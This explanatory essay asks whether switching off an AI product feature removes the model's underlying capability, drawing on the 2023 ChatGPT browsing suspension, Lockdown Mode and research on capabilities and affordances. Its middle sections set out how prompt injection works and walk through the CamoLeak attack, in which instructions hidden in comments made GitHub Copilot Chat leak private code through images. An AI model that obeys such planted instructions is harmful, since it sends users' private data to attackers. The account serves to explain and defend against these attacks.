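# Does disabling an AI product feature remove the model's capability?

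## What is switched off when a company disables an AI feature?

An AI product such as a chatbot combines a trained model with ordinary software. When the product causes harm, the company can take it offline or disable only one feature, as OpenAI did in July 2023 when it suspended web browsing in ChatGPT. Companies have withdrawn image generators and synthetic voices in the same way. Disabling a feature usually changes the software around the model and leaves the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, as they were. A copy of the weights can run on any suitable hardware, so the capability can remain after the feature is gone. Whether it does depends on which part of the product caused the harm.

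*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that they draw the boundary between "model" and "system" in different places. The paper proposes defining a model narrowly, as the trained parameters plus the architecture, which is the exact specification of how those parameters turn inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models together with an interface, any other components, and the configuration that connects them. Under these definitions, the weights are part of the model, while hidden instructions, a database of documents and most settings belong only to the system.

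Companies use "model" and "system" loosely. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filters. So when a company announces that it has changed "the model", readers can't tell from that alone whether it changed the weights.

### The path of one request

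Suppose a user gives a chatbot a private person's name and asks for that person's home address. The hazard, meaning the specific harm that a suspension should prevent, is that a stranger obtains the address.

The request enters through an interface, in this case the company's own app, which checks the user's account and may count the user's requests. Other software can send requests to the same model through an API, an interface built for programs. Some of this software consists of wrappers, which are other companies' products that pass their users' requests to the model.

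Next, the company's software places its own text in front of the user's words. This hidden text, the system prompt, sets rules for the conversation and describes any tools on offer. An input filter then examines the request. It may be a list of forbidden phrases or a second, smaller model trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If it blocks the request, the main model never receives it. (The order of these steps varies between products.)

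The weights of a language model take in a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of the model as a function from such a list to a set of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. Separate software converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. The usual rule makes the probability of a token with score z proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the "temperature", a setting that the company can change without retraining. The software then adds the chosen token to the list and runs the function again. The weights contribute only the scores and cannot open a web page themselves.

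A product needs a tool to search the web. According to developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model outputs a structured call, which another program executes. For "client tools" that program is the customer's own application; for "server tools" it runs on Anthropic's machines. The program carries out the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back through the model's weights. With server tools, a single request can set off several searches before the customer's application receives a response. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *web search tool*, an administrator at the customer's organization must switch it on before anyone there can use it.

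An output filter then checks the answer. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes some filters that run while the model is still generating the answer. These let a company cut the answer off midway. Finally, the app displays the text or picture, or plays the sound.

A company can put a switch at any of these points.

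| Where the switch sits | What the company does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Removes a button or blocks an account | Everything behind the interface, for anyone who arrives by another route |
| Hidden instructions | Deletes a tool's description or adds a prohibition | The weights and the tool |
| Input filter | Blocks requests of a certain kind | The weights, the tool, and any request that the filter misses |
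| Weights | Retrains the model or substitutes another | Any copy of the old weights still in service elsewhere |
| Tool | Stops executing the model's calls | The weights, which can still produce such calls |
| Output filter | Withholds answers of a certain kind | The weights and the tool, which still generate the answer |
| Display | Stops showing links or pictures, or playing sound | Everything up to the finished result, which may sit on a server |

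If the company disconnects search in the address case, the model may still produce a search call, but no program will act on it. If the address appeared often in the training text, the model may still produce it from its weights. For an obscure person, it will more likely produce a refusal, an admission of ignorance or a wrong address. Disconnecting search therefore removes the hazard for some people but not for others. With an output filter, the search still runs and the address still reaches the company's servers, but the user does not see it.

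Some features use a separate model. When a company disables one of these features, it stops running that model but does not change the model's weights.

### A catalog of restrictions

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, takes much of its approach from cybersecurity incident response. It groups the measures available to a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous after release under five headings: limits on users, limits on frequency, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown.

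A developer can block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list. Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications built on the model. Capability and feature restrictions, as O'Brien and colleagues group them, include a shorter context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), sessions that reset after a set number of prompts, limits on retraining by customers, output filtering, attempts to remove dangerous capabilities, and limits on autonomous action. Use case restrictions include bans on high-stakes applications, narrower versions of a model for particular jobs, and limits on tools such as web browsing. Shutdown can mean withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines, destroying the model and its data, or barring re-release until an independent review approves it.

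In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts per hour that customers may send. Programs that run the model in a loop, which used to stall several minutes into each hour, become practical, and political operatives use them to destabilize a small country's government. The company responds by restoring the old limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so changing the limit is enough to make the dangerous use feasible and later to restrict it.

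The heading "capability or feature restrictions" mixes measures that act on different things. An output filter checks what the model has produced and withholds some of it. An attempt to remove a capability changes the model's weights, either through further training or through edits meant to erase a concept. Dangerous output returns as soon as someone takes the filter away, unless the capability itself has been successfully removed. Whether such "unlearning" works is a separate question.

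O'Brien and colleagues recognize part of the difficulty. They note in a footnote that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to train it further, steers the model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove the capability. They still think it reasonable to group the techniques together to the extent that a capability is effectively gone for downstream users. That is a fair defense for their purpose, because they restrict the framework to models that the developer keeps behind an interface and say that their restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-source models. A user of that interface could not tell a perfect filter from a perfect erasure, but someone with direct access to the weights could bypass the filter and use the capability it blocked.

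Tool limits are also oddly placed under the same heading as bans on high-stakes applications. A ban in a usage policy depends on customers obeying it or on the developer catching those who don't, while disconnecting a browser works without either.

The Frontier Model Forum later sorted such measures by what they act on. Its report puts changes to weights or training under "capability limitation", training to refuse under "behavioral alignment", filters under "detection and intervention", and limits on users and outside connections under "access control". Disabling a browser is only access control under this scheme. The Forum also acknowledges that current safety training, which its members rely on to produce refusals, changes surface behavior but leaves the underlying capabilities unaltered.

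### Capabilities and affordances

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* provides more exact terms. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues wrote it at Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. The central term is "affordance", which means a resource or opportunity for influencing the world that is available to a system, such as internet access. The paper also distinguishes three senses in which a system can be capable of something.

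A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any possible set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its present position.

In Sharkey and colleagues' example, a system without internet access may be absolutely capable of browsing the web but is not contextually capable of it. A more extreme case is a trained system in cold storage, which keeps its absolute capability to act as a chatbot even though it can do nothing until someone loads it. They illustrate reachable capability with a system, "such as GPT4", that cannot add two six-digit numbers unaided but can browse to a calculator.

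A propensity, unlike a capability, is a system's tendency to do one thing rather than another among the things it can do. GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as a propensity because a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get around the refusal) showed that the system could produce the content all along.

By these definitions, disabling a tool immediately reduces contextual capability but cannot reduce absolute capability. Whether it reduces reachable capability depends on the rest of the product. If a chatbot has lost its search tool but can still run code that opens a network connection, it can still reach web pages. If it has no other way to reach them, browsing is no longer part of its reachable capability either.

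Sharkey and colleagues say a system's affordances depend on its tools, the number of people it interacts with and the guardrails around it. Most of the measures that O'Brien, Ee and Williams catalog act on affordances, such as blocking users, limiting usage rates, adding filters, disconnecting tools and even withdrawing the system from the market. Refusal training acts on propensity. Only a few measures, chiefly removing capabilities and destroying the model, target what the system could do under any conditions. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of any decision that expands a system's affordances, which would include switching browsing back on after a suspension, even if the weights have not changed.

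They assign capabilities to systems, however, and count system prompts and document databases as parts of the system. In their example, a model has no skill at cyberattacks, but the system prompt contains documentation for attack software, which makes the system as a whole dangerous. Deleting the documentation then removes more than an affordance, because it changes the system itself. But a user who can paste the same documentation into the conversation could restore the capability.

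### What it takes for a model to "have" a capability

The phrase "any possible set of affordances" is so broad that a model that cannot add six-digit numbers counts as absolutely capable of adding them, because it would succeed with a calculator. By the same reasoning, almost any language model is absolutely capable of finding an address, since some tool could do nearly all of the work. Saying that a capability survives the loss of a tool would then be true but uninformative. An informative claim has to separate what the model does from what the tool does for it.

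The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve now. A model that has lost its search tool resembles her in some ways. But the comparison works only when the model uses the tool to exercise its own ability, as the player uses a racquet. A calculator is more like a second player who serves for her, because it does the arithmetic itself.

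Harding and Sharadin adapt this philosophical tradition to machine learning. They start from a definition they believe practitioners use implicitly: a model can do something if there are some conditions in which it reliably does it. They object that the success may be a coincidence. For example, a chatbot told to output 57 whatever the question will give the right answer when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, without doing any addition.

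Harding and Sharadin propose a "conditional analysis of model abilities" to exclude such cases. A model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X when that output is best explained by its being directed at X. Roughly, the model would succeed if suitably prompted to try. They use "try" as shorthand, without claiming that there is a mind behind the output. Their behavioral test for trying is whether the output changes when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters to the task. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer from 57 to 58, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not change it. The chatbot with the fixed answer fails this test because it gives the same answer when the numbers change.

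On this account, filters, hidden prompts and plug-ins are all background conditions, so a missing tool does not by itself remove an ability. The definition requires only *some* set of conditions, which can include a connected search program. If the model's search calls change with the name in the request but not when the request is merely reworded, and they reliably lead to the right address, the model keeps the general ability after the company disconnects the search. It does lose the "deployment-specific" ability, which is the ability to do the task in the current product. Harding and Sharadin reach the same conclusion about an imaginary perfect filter, which would leave the model's ability "masked" but still present.

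It is less clear how much of "finding an address" the model itself does. Harding and Sharadin remark that a text-producing model can in practice take only those actions that text can implement. On that reading, the model produces good queries and extracts the answer from the results, while the search program does the retrieval. This seems the better description, and it makes it somewhat less paradoxical to say that a model can browse without a browser.

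Harding and Sharadin admit a problem with their account. If refusal training were so thorough that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed *if* it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. They point to an amendment that requires some action practically available to the model that would lead to the result. Disconnecting a tool doesn't raise this problem, because the model will produce search calls again once somebody connects a search program. Harding and Sharadin also set aside what people can do *with* a model, which is what matters for many hazards. For example, a model may be unable to create malware alone, while inexperienced programmers can create it with the model's help.

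Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, replace the yes-or-no question with a measurement. They treat capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, which is defined by what would happen if something struck it. Their quantity of interest is p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behavior v given features of the situation π and properties of the system θ. They identify a capability by how that probability changes as the task gets harder, and a propensity by how it changes as the incentives shift.

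The answer depends on which system the measurement describes. Voudouris and colleagues strictly distinguish the base model, the model behind filters and the full product, which have different dispositions. Likewise, a model with tools has different capabilities from the same model in isolation. A fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, while the glass and box together form a separate object with its own fragility. So a company that disconnects search can truthfully say that its *product* has lost a capability, but that alone doesn't show that the model has lost one. Voudouris and colleagues also mention tool availability as one possible dimension of π, so the two cases can instead be described as one system observed with and without its tool.

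The two accounts differ mostly in how they classify what a switch removes, but the dispositional account suggests a more useful experiment. A tester could set tasks of rising difficulty, from finding the addresses of celebrities to finding those of people with almost no public trace, and run each with search connected and disconnected. Disconnecting search might barely change the success rate for celebrities but reduce it to zero for obscure people. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features of a situation matter for a given capability, so the tester would have to start with an educated guess about what to vary.

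### Containment and narrowed exposure

The difference between a general and a deployment-specific ability matters little to a person whose address is at stake. They care whether anyone can still get the address. Suspending a feature can lead to containment, where no one can reach the hazard through any remaining access route with realistic effort, or to narrowed exposure, where fewer routes lead to it than before but at least one still does.

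A suspension contains the hazard only if, through every access route, causing the hazard would take more effort than anyone can realistically be expected to make. The routes are the app, the website, the API, other companies' products, and downloaded copies. If some routes still take no more effort than that, but fewer than before the suspension, the company has narrowed exposure. If just as many do, the suspension has done nothing against this hazard.

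When a company disables search in its app, users can no longer get an obscure person's address there. But if the company also sells access to the model through an API, a customer can connect its own search program, because the customer's application executes the calls to client tools. Anyone who uses that customer's product can then get the address as easily as they once could through the app, so disabling search has only narrowed exposure. If the company had offered the model only through its own app, with no other connection to the web, disabling search could have contained the hazard without changing the model's weights or absolute capability.

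One working route refutes a claim of containment, but failed attempts through the disabled feature don't test the other routes. Choosing E also takes judgment, because a determined stalker will put in more work than a bored teenager. And e(r) can fall without any action by the company. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer's filters hold up well until a rival's model weights leak and people use that model to devise prompts that get past the filters. The developer considers keeping access open only for approved customers, but attackers could hack into those customers' accounts and send the same prompts, so it withdraws the model entirely.

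## When does the hazard lie in a tool rather than in the model?

In May 2023 OpenAI added web browsing to ChatGPT as a test feature for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The feature, called "Browse with Bing", used Microsoft's search engine and could also follow a link and bring the page's text into the conversation. Without it, ChatGPT had only its training data, which ended in September 2021. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* describes the benefit as more timely answers, but subscribers soon found another use for it.

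Hackread's *ChatGPT's Bing Browsing Feature Disabled for Paywall Article Access* reported that users could get the text of a paywalled article by pasting the article's address into ChatGPT and asking it to print the content. According to Coinspeaker's *OpenAI Suspends Bing Integration in ChatGPT to Protect Content Owner Rights*, one Reddit user got a complete article from The Atlantic this way.

OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's Browse with Bing feature on July 3, 2023, but kept ChatGPT online. MediaPost's *Browse With Bing In ChatGPT Integration Disabled Because Of Users Bypassing Paywalls* quotes OpenAI's explanation that browsing could "occasionally display content in ways we don't want", for example when a user asked for the full text of a URL. OpenAI said it wanted "to do right by content owners" and would bring browsing back once it had fixed the problem.

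### What the browser did and what the model did

The hazard here is that someone can read an article without paying for it. The browser and the model both contributed to this.

| Step | Who or what performed it | After July 3, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the article | The user, by pasting an address | No change |
| Requesting the page | The model | No program in ChatGPT would act on the request |
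| Fetching the page | The browsing tool | Gone from ChatGPT |
| Reading the text and copying it out | The model | No change, for any text that still reached the model |

When given a pasted address, the model mostly copied. An open-ended question required much more work because the model also had to choose search queries and pick out useful results.

Two comparisons suggest that the hazard lay in how the tool fetched text rather than in the language model. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, pointed out that many tools for getting around paywalls were already available online, so a reader could get past a paywall without a chatbot. A chatbot can also search the web without creating the hazard. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* quotes a post in which the head of Bing said that Microsoft's Bing Chat had a mechanism to keep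 paywalled text out of its answers, provided that the publisher had flagged the page.

OpenAI's repair fits the view that the hazard lay in the browsing tool rather than in the model. When browsing returned about 12 weeks later, in September 2023, OpenAI announced two changes. The browser now followed robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website wants automated visitors to avoid, and it identified itself to sites so they could treat it differently from other visitors. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols* (2023) quotes the announcement, which mentions no change to the model. Publishers still had some work to do, since a site without rules for automated visitors gained little from a browser that obeyed such rules.

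OpenAI's notice covered only its own browsing feature. ChatGPT also ran plugins, small add-ons from other companies, and Hackread describes the ones that connected it to the internet as the most sought-after. A plugin that fetched pages by address could have produced the same result wherever a publisher's site sent it the full text. A developer could also write a program to fetch the page and send the text to one of OpenAI's models through the API, but the program would already have the article before the model did anything, so the model would add only convenience. ChatGPT could likewise still summarize or reproduce an article that a user pasted in, but that user would already have the article.

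The suspension ended the hazard in OpenAI's own browser but only reduced total exposure across all routes. In the terms introduced earlier, ChatGPT lost a contextual capability. The model kept the absolute capability to read and copy text, which was close to harmless by itself because it does not get anyone past a paywall.

The Decoder called the suspension self-protection and argued that publishers stood to lose far more from chatbots that rework freely available text than from a few leaky paywalls. The dispute is over which hazard OpenAI should have addressed. If the hazard is that readers stop visiting publishers' sites, disabling one browser for paying subscribers does little to reduce it.

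Some of the text at issue was also available to the model without the browser. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit from the same summer, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on their books without permission and that ChatGPT could summarize them. A model may reproduce a memorized passage with every tool disconnected, just as it may reproduce a widely published address. Disabling the browser could therefore protect an article from June 2023, which was too recent to be in the training data, but might not protect a famous one from 2015. The publisher would have the same complaint about both.

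### Measuring what a tool adds

In the paywall case, the tool's contribution is easy to separate from the model's because the browser did nearly everything that mattered. For harder tasks, a tester can give the same model the same questions with and without its tools and compare the scores.

BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI published in April 2025, shows that a browser may achieve little without a model that can use it well. The test contains 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science and history. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that human trainers wrote questions that were hard to solve but had short answers that were easy to check. The trainers also confirmed that the questions defeated existing systems, including ChatGPT with and without browsing and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long online investigations.

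ChatGPT with browsing could open web pages and still failed on these questions. To find an obscure answer, the model has to decide what to search for next, which results to trust and when to give up on a lead. The browser only supplies the pages. A company could therefore make a browsing product much more capable, for both helpful and harmful uses, by training the model to search better without changing the browser.

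BrowseComp does not measure how much browsing helps in general. It includes only questions that ChatGPT failed with browsing switched on, so it leaves out the many questions that one quick search can answer. When someone asks for yesterday's election result, for example, the tool provides almost all of the benefit.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that they are meant to have clear answers that a quick internet search won't find. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent model released only to selected organizations in April 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a results guide also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its score without tools was 7.9 percentage points lower, or about 88% of its score with them.

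In the run with tools, the model could search the web, but it could also run code and compress its earlier work so that it could continue for up to three million tokens. Some of those 7.9 points may therefore have come from doing calculations in code or working longer, rather than from search. To measure the effect of search alone, a tester would have to switch off only the search tool.

The testers also had to keep the model from looking up the exam's answers. They blocked sites known to discuss the exam, and a second model reviewed the transcripts for answers taken from such sites. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. Without these precautions, the score with tools would partly have measured how widely the answers had leaked.

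A useful number for a suspension is the share of the original success rate that remains once the tool is gone. It was about 88% for Mythos Preview on the exam. For ChatGPT and a paywalled article published after September 2021, it was roughly zero. The closer this share is to zero, the more reasonable it is to say that the hazard lies in the tool. The share can change without any change to the tool, because a later model may know more by itself. It can also differ a great deal between tasks that an average puts together, and a company that wants to contain one particular harm should measure that harm. (The comparison works in the other direction too, since a search tool can give a model back knowledge that its developer filtered out of the training data.)

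### Data theft through connected tools

Removing an integration works best against a kind of data theft that requires three conditions at once. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an assistant is at risk if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world.

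In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions into an email or web page and waits for somebody's assistant to read it, so he doesn't need to break into anything. The language model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence of tokens, and it has no reliable way to determine whose instructions it should follow. If the attacker's instructions are to send the user's private files to a given address, the assistant may well comply. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the instructions come from the user rather than a third party.

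The chance of a theft of private data is a × m × b × c, where *a* is the chance that the attacker's text reaches the model, *m* the chance that the model then follows it, *b* the chance that private data is within reach when it does, and *c* the chance that the data can get out. Training can reduce *m*, but nobody has yet reduced it to zero. Disconnecting a tool can set *b* or *c* to zero, which makes the chance of theft zero however easily the model can be fooled.

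Merely reducing *m* offers limited reassurance, because attackers can try again. Willison is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from his failures should do better.

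Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should be able to do at most two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. In its example, a spam email contains instructions for an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot to collect the contents of the user's inbox and send them to the attacker.

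Meta describes several ways to prevent this. Email-Bot could process messages only from trusted senders, so that the spam never reaches the model. It could run in a test environment with no real data, where it may follow the spam's instructions but has nothing to steal. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. None of these requires a better model. An email assistant with no access to real email is useless, and one that reads only messages from close friends isn't much better, so restricting what it sends is usually the practical choice.

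Companies have mostly done the same. Willison lists attacks of this type on more than a dozen products between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Amazon Q and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone. He says the makers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the path by which stolen data could leave.

Planted instructions can still do harm after that path is closed. Meta's rule covers "changing state" as well as communicating because an assistant that can't send anything may still be able to delete files. Meta also says its rule does not protect against false statements in the assistant's answer, or against a user who approves a warning without reading it.

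An agent can sometimes read the open web, access private data and communicate externally in the same session, as long as it never has all three abilities at once. In Meta's example, the agent starts with open web access and no private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. It must not regain that ability later in the session, because an instruction planted on a web page may still be in the conversation and could then make the agent send out private data.

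### The GitHub Copilot case

In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found such a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant built into a site where companies store their source code. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale.

GitHub lets people add hidden comments to a proposed code change. These comments do not show on the page, but Copilot Chat still read them. An outsider could therefore hide instructions that a project's owner would not see but the assistant would read when working for that owner, with access to the owner's private code. The data could then be sent out through images. When a chat answer contains an image, the user's software requests it from a server, and the request can carry information. GitHub had a defense against images from outside addresses, but Mayraz got around it by using GitHub's own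 image service. He showed that the attack could steal access keys and descriptions of unfixed security flaws.

By August 14, 2025, GitHub had told him that it had fixed the problem. Legit Security says GitHub completely disabled image display in Copilot Chat. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes the fix as preventing anyone from using the image service to leak sensitive information. The two accounts differ on how much GitHub switched off, but both say it blocked a route for data to leave, and neither mentions retraining the model.

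Removing the programming assistant's ability to display pictures stopped this theft because the attack needed it. Displaying pictures looks like the least dangerous thing the assistant does, and it has nothing to do with what the model knows. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, describe fault tree analysis, a standard method for finding such points. Engineers start from a known hazard and work backward to the failures that could combine to cause it. This theft requires every branch of the tree, so cutting any one prevents it.

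Whether the fix contained the hazard depends on how broadly the hazard is defined. Turning off images closed the silent route. But Mayraz could also control what Copilot said to other users and make it recommend malicious code or links, which turning off images does not prevent. SecurityWeek also describes a version in which the stolen data is part of a link and is sent when the user clicks it. That route would remain unless GitHub also restricted links, though it requires a careless user.

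The evidence of actual harm is weaker than the severity score might suggest. *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classifies the case as an incident with "realized or imminent harm", but it bases this on demonstrations and names no victim. The demonstrations are good evidence that the attack worked before the fix, but they can't show whether anyone else had used it.

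### Cutting the connection on purpose

OpenAI has since made this sort of repair available as a setting called Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for organizations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting turns off or limits features that connect ChatGPT to the web or to other services, including agent mode, Deep Research, file downloads and images in answers. The company calls these restrictions "deterministic". The software will not make a blocked connection, even if a planted instruction leads the model to request one.

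Browsing still works in Lockdown Mode, but only with stored copies of web pages. Opening a live page sends a request to that page's server, and the address in the request can contain private data. Reading a copy stored on OpenAI's machines sends nothing to an attacker. The setting doesn't affect image generation or image uploads.

A browser can thus create two different hazards. In 2023 the problem was the text it brought in, while Lockdown Mode addresses the data it can send out. Limiting the browser to stored pages would not have protected The Atlantic if the stored copy contained the whole article. Obeying robots.txt does not protect a user if the site receiving their data allows automated visitors.

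OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that planted instructions can still arrive in a stored page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. It also says that the setting cannot guarantee that no data will leave. In workplaces, administrators decide which outside apps stay connected, and data can leave through an app that can write somewhere an attacker can read. Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, keeps its network access, and users with personal accounts can turn the protection off for a single chat. The setting may come very close to containment for a conversation with no connected apps, but the same person's other conversations can remain exposed.

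Users can also undo a company's fix by installing their own tools. Even if the company has blocked every way for data to leave its product, it can't control whether a user adds a new one. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for connecting tools from different makers to an assistant, and Willison mainly worries that it encourages people to combine those tools freely. One GitHub connector met all of his conditions by itself because it could read public reports that anyone could write, open private code, and publish proposed changes that outsiders could see.

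### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would say these cases illustrate a general rule. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be ordinary, such as a reminder about a deadline. The harmful part is in the link or attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biology, where most of what a would-be terrorist needs to ask is ordinary science, and about disinformation, where true but misleading statements can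 do more damage than false ones. They conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

The argument depends on the model lacking information. If a harmful request and a harmless one contain the same words, no amount of training will let the model tell them apart. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs are objectionable in any context, such as child sexual abuse material and memorized copyrighted text. They also limit their claim mostly to deliberate misuse and think it applies less to prompt injection.

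Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024), agreeing with a number of their points but objecting to the blanket statement. He argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, and others at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it. Choosing between them takes skill and careful thought.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe less than their titles suggest, since they allow exceptions and say that training models to refuse is not useless. The questions also differ slightly, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask where one can judge whether something is safe, while O'Keefe asks where it makes sense to intervene. A hazard that depends on context may still be easiest to fix in the model.

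McDermid and colleagues mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on the first question. In traditional safety engineering, a hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, and a capability by itself is not a hazard. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people, while the most important control for the same robot in a factory may be a way to disable it before maintenance. They also report from experience that it is difficult to analyze a component apart from its use, because there are so many possible uses. However, they observe that one capability, such as a model's ability to act autonomously, could be a common cause of many different harms. This supports O'Keefe's side, because if a single capability contributes to twenty hazards, changing the model once may be better than finding the right tool to disconnect for each hazard.

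The paywall case largely supports Narayanan and Kapoor. When a user asks for the full text of an article, the model has no information about whether that user has a subscription or whether the publisher objects. The publisher does, and OpenAI's fix let publishers' sites control the browser's access. OpenAI could instead have trained the model never to print a whole page, but this would have blocked people who wanted the text of a law or an out-of-copyright poem. That restriction might be acceptable, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves defend a blanket refusal to generate nude images. But when the model reproduces an article it has memorized, no browser is involved, so any remedy has to stop the model from producing the text or filter it out before it reaches the user. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that copyrighted text of this kind is among the exceptions to their argument.

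Prompt injection is a more awkward case for them. The weakness is in the model, and Meta calls it a fundamental, unsolved problem in all language models, but for now it can be reliably fixed only in the tools. A model that reliably ignored planted instructions would protect every product built on it, including combinations of tools that users put together themselves and no company checks. O'Keefe is right that such a model would be worth having, but until someone builds one, a company with data to protect is better off cutting the connection than waiting.

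Neither position makes turning off a tool useful against harmful expertise. The exam scores suggest that a strong model needs no tools for most of the expert questions it can answer. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Checking who the customer is supplies some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor argue a model lacks. But Anthropic needs the check because of what the model itself can do, and disconnecting Fable's search tool would not replace it.

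## Does suspending image generation remove the ability to make the images?

Suspending image generation leaves the ability to make images in the model's weights. An image generator is a trained model, unlike a browser, which is ordinary software with no learned skills. In some products, the image generator is a second model that the chatbot's language model uses as a tool. In others, the same model writes the answers and produces the pictures. How a company can block access to the ability depends on which design it uses.

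### Separate and built-in image generators

In the separate design, when a user asks the chatbot for a picture of a lighthouse, the language model writes a text prompt describing one, and the product sends that prompt to an image model. The image model is often a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture that fits the prompt is left. ChatGPT used OpenAI's DALL·E models in this way, and Google's Gemini app used Imagen 2, a diffusion model.

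If the company stops sending prompts to the image model, the chatbot's users can't get pictures, but neither model loses any ability. The language model never made the images, and it can still write a good image prompt for the user to paste into somebody else's generator. The image model can still generate images for every other product the company connects to it. The company could go further and stop running the image model everywhere. The chatbot would still answer in text, but nobody could get a picture from that model until the company started it again (assuming no one else has a copy).

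When image generation is built into a chatbot's model, a company can't suspend it by shutting down a separate image model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts DALL·E with GPT-4o's image generation, which is "autoregressive" and embedded in ChatGPT. An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. The company can refuse requests for pictures, stop its software from turning the model's output into a picture, or withhold the finished picture. But it has to keep running the model's weights, because the chatbot uses them to write.

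A company can place these blocks at several points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes three sets of automatic checks around a later image generator. One examines the text of a request before generation begins, another any pictures the user supplied, and the last the finished picture before the user sees it.

A developer can also change the model's weights. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, Meta built a model named Chameleon that could generate both images and text, but removed the weights for generating images before releasing it.

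### An ability that users waited ten months for

GPT-4o shows how much a model's abilities can differ from the features offered to users. OpenAI announced it on May 13, 2024, as a single neural network that could take in and produce text, sound and images. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) includes a series of sample images of a robot typing a journal. In the first, the typed words are large and legible. In later ones, the robot adds an entry and then tears the page in half, and the words are still readable on both pieces.

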